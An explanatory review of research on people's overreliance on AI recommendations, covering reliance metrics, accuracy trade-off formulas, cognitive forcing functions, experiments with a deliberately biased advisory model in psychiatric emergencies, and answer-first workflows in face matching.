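# Deliberation structures that reduce overreliance on AI recommendations

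## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. The problem arises wherever software makes a suggestion and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail. Organisations keep a person in that role largely to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments have repeatedly found that people miss many of them. Deliberation structures are ways of organising the decision to help people catch more. A hospital might ask its doctors to write down a diagnosis before the software shows its own, or a committee might appoint one member to argue against whatever the software recommends. These structures can also lead people to reject correct advice, so evaluating them requires measuring both how often people accept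 wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, then combining the two results.

### The standard set-up

Most experiments use what Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call AI-advised decision making. An AI makes a recommendation about a case, sometimes with an explanation. A person looks at the case and the recommendation, then decides. The experimenters know the right answer and make sure that the AI is sometimes wrong.

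Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that they do not follow. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a person receives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, follows 12 of the wrong ones and turns down 8 of the right ones. Overreliance is 60% (12 of 20) and underreliance is 10% (8 of 80). Because the two rates have different denominators, the overreliance rate is six times the underreliance rate even though the person makes 12 errors of the first kind and 8 of the second.

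Both rates describe behaviour, but trust is an attitude, and people do not always act in line with it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

The usual goal of pairing a person with an AI is complementary performance, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. Researchers often propose explaining the AI's reasoning as a remedy for overreliance, but explanations have rarely produced complementary performance.

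### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The overreliance rate captures errors of commission well, but it captures errors of omission only if the experimenters count the absence of an alarm as a recommendation. They might do so when software that marks suspicious spots on a scan leaves a tumour unmarked.

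Automation bias is only one explanation of overreliance, because a person can also follow a wrong recommendation after checking it carefully and finding it convincing.

The most common psychological explanation of overreliance is a dual-process account, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking that takes little effort (System 1) from slow, analytical thinking that takes a lot (System 2). In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) summarise the view among researchers that overreliance on AI often arises when people default to System 1. They follow a quick rule, such as "this system is usually right", rather than weighing each recommendation, and they continue until something makes them stop and reason about the case in front of them. Romeo and Conti connect this to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis,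 that people minimise mental effort where they can.

A more accurate AI can make overreliance worse. Accepting its recommendations without checking gives the right answer more often, so people have less reason to check. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research in which higher accuracy strengthened trust and made automation bias more likely.

The dual-process account gives designers a reason to interrupt people, but people who are interrupted may still reason badly. Someone who stops to think about a case that is too hard for them may reject good advice as readily as bad advice.

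### What a change in reliance does to accuracy

For a task with two possible answers the trade-off has an exact form. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *o* overreliance and *u* underreliance. The final decision is right in two situations. Either the AI was right and the person followed it, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *u*) of all cases, or the AI was wrong and the person rejected it, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). With only two answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. So:

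team accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same identity, written as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

The person in the example above, with *p* = 0.80, *o* = 0.60 and *u* = 0.10, has an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.08, or 80%. Suppose a design that makes people more careful cuts overreliance from 0.60 to 0.40 but raises underreliance from 0.10 to 0.20. Accuracy then falls to 0.64 + 0.12, or 76%, because in every hundred cases people catch four more wrong recommendations but reject eight more right ones.

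The break-even rule follows by subtraction. A design improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × (fall in *o*) > *p* × (rise in *u*)

Each point of underreliance therefore lowers accuracy *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as a point of overreliance. That ratio is 4 at 80% AI accuracy and 19 at 95%. The table shows how much underreliance can rise before it cancels the accuracy gained from a 20-point cut in overreliance. It also shows the accuracy lost if a design raises the rejection rate by 10 points for right and wrong advice alike.

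| AI accuracy | Affordable rise in underreliance | Accuracy lost to 10 points of indiscriminate doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 8 points |
| 95% | 1.1 points | 9 points |

Indiscriminate doubt therefore does more harm when the AI is more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's and falls steadily as they override more. They also show that when people follow less than 2*p* − 1 of the advice, where *p* is the AI's accuracy, they cannot beat the AI, however well they choose what to override. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, this threshold is 80%.

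To beat the AI, a person must override more wrong recommendations than right ones. The person in the worked example overrides eight of each and so scores 80%, the same as the AI alone. Chance can distort this comparison in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows seven randomly chosen recommendations out of ten from a 70%-accurate AI still outscores the AI about 18% of the time.

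The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often false in medicine or law. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the largest acceptable rise in underreliance also triples, from 5 points to 15 at 80% accuracy. A design that lowers accuracy can therefore be worth using, but its defenders need to state how much worse they consider one error than the other.

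Rejecting wrong advice improves accuracy less in tasks with many possible answers, because the person still has to find the right one, as a doctor does after rejecting a wrong diagnosis. If people find it only half the time, each rejection of wrong advice adds half as much accuracy as it would in a task with two options. Rejecting right advice is still always an error, so at 80% accuracy, the rise in such rejections that would cancel the gain drops from 5 points to 2.5. Schoeffer and colleagues note that their breakdown does not apply to tasks with many possible answers, because the number of correct overrides can no longer be calculated from final accuracy and the rate of following advice.

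### Comparing a first judgement with the final one

The plain overreliance rate has a deeper problem, which is that it can count mistakes the AI didn't cause. When a person's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, the person may have made the same mistake independently.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for two answers. The person judges the case alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final judgement. They keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, and they compute two rates:

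- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person moved to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Higher is better on both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, set the older way of counting beside this one for all eight possible sequences:

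| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by first and final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
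| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights helped people accept good corrections, raising relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. They did not significantly change how well people resisted bad corrections, with relative self-reliance at 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

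These figures also show how much of the plain overreliance rate can come from people's own errors. About 55% of first answers in the experiment were right. If we assume, for illustration, that this rate was the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and that nobody abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed, then people without highlights would have ended up agreeing with about 60% of the wrong advice. They would have already made the same mistake in about 45% of cases where the AI was wrong, and switched from a right answer after seeing the advice in only about 15%. A design that helps people resist persuasion can reduce only those switches, so reducing the other errors would require making people better at the task.

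The method requires a separate first judgement, which many real decisions do not include, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. Asking for one may also change the result, since people can anchor on what they have already said. Because the method leaves out cases of initial agreement, the two rates alone are not enough to calculate accuracy. The formula also requires how often people were right to begin with.

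An accuracy gain in an experiment is little evidence of a gain in practice unless we know how often the AI in that experiment was wrong. In the hotel experiment, the model behind the advice was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that participants saw right and wrong advice equally often. Otherwise, each person would have seen very few wrong recommendations. Suppose a design cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points and raises underreliance by 10. Accuracy then rises by 5 points if the advice is right half the time, but falls by almost 6 if it is right 86% of the time. The second figure is only a projection, because people might behave differently with a more accurate AI.

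### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely overall from being unable to tell which recommendations to follow.

In published results, many human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more. Yet most of the teams' errors, as usually counted, come from following the AI when it was wrong. Both can be true. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person follows 14 of its 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. The person makes 22 errors, 14 of them from following wrong advice, but would have made only 20 by accepting every recommendation.

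To separate the two failings, Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because reliance has no meaning when the two agree from the start. They calculate how well an ideally rational decision-maker would do by choosing between the two answers with full use of the available information. They then repeat the calculation, but require the ideal decision-maker to side with the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The resulting drop in performance is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between this constrained decision-maker and the real participants is the loss from siding with the AI on the wrong cases.

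A deliberation structure that makes people warier in general can reduce only the loss from relying too much. If the larger loss comes from poor discrimination between good and bad recommendations, the structure has to give people a way to spot the bad ones.

### What researchers report in practice

Current research practice makes these measures hard to apply. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance, so readers of the other 14 may see that a design reduced overreliance without learning whether it also increased underreliance. In 20 of the experiments, participants made a judgement before seeing the advice. Twenty used lay participants, mostly crowd workers recruited online, who may not respond to advice as doctors or judges would.

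"Overreliance" can also refer to different quantities. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of correct initial answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of cases where they initially disagreed with the AI. For the same behaviour, this usually gives a much lower figure than the share of wrong recommendations that people followed.

Simple agreement with the AI is even less informative, because it includes decisions that people would have made without the AI. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies.

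Appropriate reliance can rise overall even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall figure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that, compared with explanations that listed important features, explanations that showed example cases made people better at accepting correct advice when their own answers were wrong, but worse at keeping their own answers when those were right.

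Nearly all of these measures assume that the AI gives one recommendation and the person accepts or rejects it. Work with a chatbot rarely follows that pattern. Liu and colleagues had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors, then assessed how far those errors had shaped the finished work. Because the experimenters had planted the errors, they knew which wrong claims to look for. Underreliance is harder to measure, because a single reply may contain dozens of sound statements and a person can leave most of them out for good reasons.

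## Cognitive forcing functions: a meal-planning experiment and a later failure in psychiatry

A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a decision that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes the person reason about the case. It is one remedy if people follow wrong advice because they accept it without much thought. The idea comes from medicine, where its proponents wanted to protect doctors from their own first impressions. In the best-known experiment with AI advice, forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter, but overall accuracy barely changed.

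### Origins in medical diagnosis

Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments stem from errors of thinking. Doctors could learn to prevent these by monitoring their own reasoning (metacognition) and applying a deliberate rule wherever a known mistake was likely. For instance, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray might always look for a second injury before moving on.

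Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed such rules in a wider family of forcing functions. The strongest make an error impossible, as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards. Milder versions include checklists and looking for evidence against one's first impression. The review also covers planned time-outs in the operating room. It notes that some emergency physicians leave the nurse's notes unread until they have assessed the patient themselves, which resembles an answer-first workflow.

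The evidence for forcing functions was thin. Of the nine that Croskerry and colleagues list, four have no published examples. The most impressive results came from checklists that reduced catheter infections and surgical deaths. But the catheter checklist made sure that staff carried out procedures already known to work, which is different from improving someone's judgement about an uncertain diagnosis.

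Direct tests on diagnosis were mostly disappointing. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) studied 191 senior medical students, 145 of whom took a 90-minute seminar on two common biases and how to counter them. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed test cases on a computer. When a case had two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. When a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the correct, less common one.

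The researchers also included cases with only one correct diagnosis. In these, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students named a second problem that did not exist, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups were at least as likely to name a second problem when there was none as when there was one. More searching would not have helped them much, because they could not tell whether a second problem they found was real. However, the researchers did not assign students at random, and they had so few untrained students that they could reliably detect only an improvement of about 20 points or more.

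A seminar can also fail because people forget it within weeks. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, put the prompt on the screen instead. They randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten cases with or without a checklist called SLOW, which had questions about whether they were sure, what was lacking, what the opposite view would be and what the worst case was. Those given the checklist had to complete it before moving on to the next case. Among the 76 participants with usable answers, those with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The checklist group did not take reliably longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some simply clicked through. In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud liked it and felt it made them more careful.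 The trial had aimed for 168 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

A more basic objection to the programme is that doctors may not know enough. Norman and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, conclude that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a more mixed record. It cites a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who were trained in cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children.

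Forcing functions might be more promising for AI advice. A person who would have been right alone but follows a wrong AI suggestion already has the necessary knowledge. The forcing function only has to get them to consider the answer they would have reached alone.

### The meal-planning experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the medical idea of cognitive forcing functions to AI advice. They suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because people rarely work through them and instead take their presence as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, designers need to get people to read the explanations they are already given.

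The task was simple enough for crowd workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose first the ingredient to remove and then its replacement, each from a list of about ten. A participant who guessed had about a 10% chance of removing the right ingredient and about a 1% chance of getting both choices right.

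The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It chose the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. In the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing the one with the second most, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so people could spot the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but most real AI errors are harder to check.

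There were six versions of the interface:

- **No AI:** people saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the advice appeared at once, with estimates of how much each suggested replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.
- **Uncertainty:** this version added a statement of the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.
- **On demand:** people saw the advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.
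- **Update:** people answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are the forcing functions, and the researchers had a different reason for each. They expected people who had asked for an explanation to pay attention to it. They thought people who had already answered would be curious about why the AI disagreed, and people left waiting would form their own hypothesis and then check the advice against it. Other experimenters have since studied the answer-first version in more detail, in face matching and medical diagnosis.

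Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two interfaces, and the AI was wrong on three questions in each set. The researchers kept 199 of the 260 people they recruited, excluding 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report.

### Fewer wrong suggestions followed, but no gain in accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two interfaces that showed advice immediately and compared them with the three forcing functions, also pooled. The results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove, were as follows.

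| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Right, when the AI was right (rough calculation) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The second row, which covers the cases the AI got wrong, is the most striking. People working alone were right about half the time, while people given immediate advice were almost never right. Forcing functions more than tripled the number of right answers compared with immediate advice, but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost.

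The last row is an estimate made by subtraction, because the paper does not report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, and those cases contributed only 2 of the 56 percentage points of accuracy for people with immediate advice. The other 54 points came from the remaining three quarters of cases, so these people were right in about 72% of those. The same calculation gives about 67% for people with forcing functions. Every error in these cases meant not choosing the AI's correct ingredient, so underreliance rose from about 28% to 33%.

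That five-point rise could easily be chance, because it is derived from overall accuracy figures that each have a standard error of about two points. But it does explain why overall accuracy stayed flat. In every hundred cases, forcing functions led people to give about five more right answers when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right.

With a more accurate AI, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy. If forcing always added 19 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and subtracted 5 when it was right, it would help only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. The experiment was close to that break-even point. Forcing would raise accuracy by seven points if the AI were right 50% of the time, and lower it by between two and three points if the AI were right 90% of the time.

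Overreliance also caused fewer errors than failing to use correct advice, even without forcing. People who received immediate advice made 44 mistakes per hundred cases, about 16 from following wrong advice and about 21 from failing to use correct advice. With forcing, the figures were roughly 12 and 25. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, well above either group.

In the on-demand version, people who never clicked the button did not reject the AI's advice, because they never saw it. Lower agreement with the AI in this group could therefore mean that people read the advice more carefully or that they read it less often. Only more careful reading would help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

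In the aggregate, people who stopped following wrong advice found the right answer. Agreement with wrong advice fell by 16 points and right answers rose by 19, while other mistakes hardly changed. With ten options, people could have switched to another wrong answer, and the result probably depended largely on how visible the AI's errors were.

Forcing helped less on the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 3% to 9%, still half the 18% people achieved without AI. The share who followed the AI's entire wrong suggestion went from 30% to 26%, which is not a reliable difference. Across all cases, 35% of answers were completely correct with immediate advice and 33% with forcing.

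The three forcing functions did not differ reliably on any measure, so the experiment gives no basis for choosing among them. It could have detected only a large difference. The analysis of wrong advice covers 663 decisions across five interfaces, or about 130 for each if they were evenly spread, and every participant contributed several. The effects of a 30-second wait and a full answer-first procedure might differ considerably without the difference showing up in these data.

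### Who benefited, and what they thought of it

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing functions would mainly help people who like to think hard, so they gave participants a four-item questionnaire and split them at the median score. The bottom row again comes from subtraction.

| | High need for cognition: immediate advice | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: immediate advice | Low: forcing |
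|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Right, all cases | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Right, when the AI was right (rough calculation) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |

When the advice appeared immediately, people who enjoy thinking (those high in need for cognition) caught the AI's errors about as rarely as people low in need for cognition, 8% and 9% of the time. They look more gullible in the first row because they followed 77% of wrong suggestions, while the low group followed 50%. But the low group followed less wrong advice only because they more often picked a different wrong ingredient. In a task with many options, a low overreliance rate can mean that people are making other mistakes.

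Forcing reliably reduced overreliance only in the high group, which was also the only group to become reliably better at the complete task when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions may widen the gap between people who enjoy effort and people who don't. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they tested each half separately, and an effect can be statistically significant in one half but not the other even if the two effects don't differ. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one group and 13 in the other, and by a rough calculation the standard error of that seven-point gap is about 11 points. For complete answers, the gap is six points with a standard error of about four. Both groups became substantially better at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

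Even so, later researchers have taken the finding as a reason to adapt support to the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites it in choosing need for cognition as a relevant individual difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest varying the support by case, using forcing only where a model predicts that it will improve the decision. That would address the accuracy problem, since forcing helps only on the cases that the AI gets wrong. But it requires predicting which cases those are, and a designer who could do that could use the predictions to improve the AI or to warn people directly.

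Participants found the forcing functions harder to use. On a five-point scale, they rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with forcing and 2.64 with immediate advice. Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower with forcing, but not reliably so. Participants who trusted or liked their interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

People high in need for cognition seemed to gain most from the forcing functions, but their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Other participants' ratings did not change reliably. An organisation that chose an interface by asking its users would probably have dropped the forcing functions. In the SLOW trial, doctors who were interviewed liked the checklist, but the trial found no gain in accuracy, so users' opinions can mislead in either direction.

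### Psychiatric emergencies

A single task about carbohydrates doesn't show whether forcing functions work where mistakes matter more, such as in psychiatry. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, recommended research on how to get psychiatrists to think more analytically about AI advice. It noted that nobody had explored how forcing strategies might affect psychiatric decisions.

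A later experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three cognitive forcing interventions with 373 participants. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

One possible reason is that people have less evidence to check the AI's recommendation against in such cases. Someone who looks again at a plate of food can see an ingredient the AI missed, but rereading a description of a distressed man doesn't settle whether he will become violent, and the reader may use the extra time to find reasons to agree with the AI. Bias is also hard to detect one case at a time. If software recommends calling the police more often for one group of patients than for another, each recommendation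 can look reasonable, and people can see the pattern only by comparing many of them.

An earlier experiment on mental health emergencies changed the advice instead of adding a thinking step. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

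One group decided without AI. The others received advice from a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had trained either to be even-handed or to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Of those who received advice, some saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and no flag if it had not.

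Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. If a clinician would have called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 40% of African-American men in the same circumstances. For non-experts, the corresponding odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. When the model only flagged risk, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a reliable disparity.

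The wording mattered because it changed how far people followed the model. The biased model's instruction to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so (odds ratio 2.82), while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect (0.87). To assess the disparities, Adam and colleagues tested whether each group's bias differed from zero, not whether it differed between wordings. A rough comparison of their confidence intervals suggests that the change in wording clearly reduced the religious disparity but may not have reduced the racial one among clinicians.

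Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its instructions multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while its flags multiplied them by 1.57. Among non-experts the figures were 2.87 and 1.18, though the 1.18 could be due to chance. The experiment did not score decisions as right or wrong, so it yields no rates of overreliance or underreliance. It does show the familiar pattern of people becoming less responsive to advice in general, with some sign that clinicians still used the unbiased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

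The two experiments differed in more than the intervention, so they don't establish that rewording works in psychiatry and forcing does not. But a person who receives a flag still has to judge whether the risk justifies calling the police, whereas a person who receives an instruction can simply agree.

### When a forcing result is informative

In an April 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that research of this kind disappointed her. She reasoned that if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, then researchers were wrong to assume those people had been deciding deliberately. She thought the harder problems involve people who reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs or intuitions. In a follow-up comment, she suggested that forcing functions would be better used as a baseline. The effect of an interruption estimates how much attention alone can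 achieve, and any more elaborate remedy should have to improve on it.

The meal-planning experiment partly supports her claim. When the AI was wrong, showing its advice immediately lowered accuracy by 41 points compared with no AI, and forcing functions recovered 19 of those points. If the forcing functions did make people pay attention, inattention explains a little under half of the drop.

The update version suggests what some of the rest might be. People in that group gave their own answer before seeing any advice, as people without AI did, so about half of them should have started with the right ingredient on the cases the AI got wrong. Yet the three forcing functions averaged only 27% correct on those cases, and the update group did not differ reliably from the others. Unless its true figure was much higher than the average, many of its members must have switched from the right answer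 to the AI's wrong one. They had already thought about the case, so another reminder to think seems unlikely to help them.

The experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of attention, though. The on-demand version also let people avoid the advice, and the update version gave them an answer of their own to defend. The 30-second wait comes closest to testing a pause alone. All three forcing functions also came with the same explanation of the AI's advice. The theory was that forcing would make people use the explanations, but the results are equally compatible with people ignoring them and looking harder at the photograph.

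Researchers can also make Hullman's proposed comparison in reverse, by adding a forcing step to a simpler remedy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did this with warnings about manipulative chatbots and found no clear benefit from also requiring a written response.

A forcing function can fail because people were already thinking as well as they could, or because it did not make them think more. Sherbino and colleagues raise the first possibility about their students, who as novices may already have been reasoning slowly and analytically. The SLOW checklist may have failed for the second reason, since people who used it did not take reliably longer than those who did not.

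## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer: face matching and medical diagnosis

In an answer-first workflow, people record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. They have to do the thinking that overreliant people skip, so they can't simply copy the AI. But the update version of the meal-planning experiment suggested that people may still abandon a right answer they worked out themselves. Radiologists in a later experiment had the opposite problem and hardly changed their answers.

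### Two possible anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information people receive. In the classic account by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people start from that information and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort and they settle for the first plausible answer. When an AI's diagnosis arrives with a scan, it can become the anchor, so that the doctor looks for signs that it is right and stops after finding some.

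Asking people to answer first lets them examine the case without that anchor. It also shows them when they disagree with the AI, which they might never discover if they read its advice first. But their own answer can become an anchor too. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research showing that people find decisions hard to reverse and tend to feel more regret when they do reverse one, even if the result is better.

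Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a formula that can express both risks. For a yes-or-no question, a person's final odds on "yes" are:

final odds = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each kind of evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. For a perfectly rational person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. Its "yes" should then multiply the odds of yes by 70/30, or 2.3. Someone with β = 2 multiplies them by 5.4, which would be correct for an AI that was right 84% of the time. An answer-first workflow should lower β, but it may raise γ if people start treating their first answer as settled.

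Designers can show the AI's advice alongside the case, after the person's first answer, only when that answer disagrees with the AI's, only on request, or after a fixed delay, such as the 30-second wait in the meal-planning experiment.

### Face matching

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared three of these orders on a task common in border control, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They recruited members of the public in Germany online and offered a bonus to the top tenth of performers. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often.

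In the experiment closest to an answer-first workflow, 86 people each judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict shown beside the faces, and 40 with "conditional advice". With conditional advice, people first answered alone, and if the AI's verdict differed from theirs, they saw it and answered again. The researchers rotated the pairs so that each one appeared in every condition.

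The first two rows below give errors per hundred pairs. The two rates at the bottom are those errors divided by the number of pairs the AI got wrong (7.5) or right (92.5).

| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's wrong verdict | 2.12 | 2.82 |
| Final answer contradicted the AI's right verdict | 5.58 | 4.01 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |
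| Overreliance | 28% | 38% |
| Underreliance | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Contrary to what one would expect from the design, people who answered first shared more of the AI's errors and rejected fewer of its correct verdicts. The difference in overall accuracy was too small to be reliable.

Kokje and colleagues also report the result more favourably, with conditional advice cutting overreliance from 2.12% of all cases to 0.9%. The 0.9% counts only cases in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer. It excludes another 1.92% in which people made the AI's mistake on their own and so never saw its advice. There is an argument for excluding these cases, since the AI did not persuade those people. But the 2.12% presumably includes about as many independent mistakes, because people judged the same faces in both conditions. If those are excluded too, the AI misled people in about 0.2% of cases when they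 saw its advice from the start, compared with 0.9% when they saw it after giving a first answer.

The first answers also show that recording an answer did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, 74% of first answers were right. When people saw the wrong verdict alongside the faces, they were right 72% of the time, but when they saw it after answering, only 62% of their final answers were right. Perhaps a verdict that appears only when people disagree with it looks like a correction, even though the researchers had told participants that a disagreement did not mean they were wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, and the experiment included only nine pairs that the AI got wrong.

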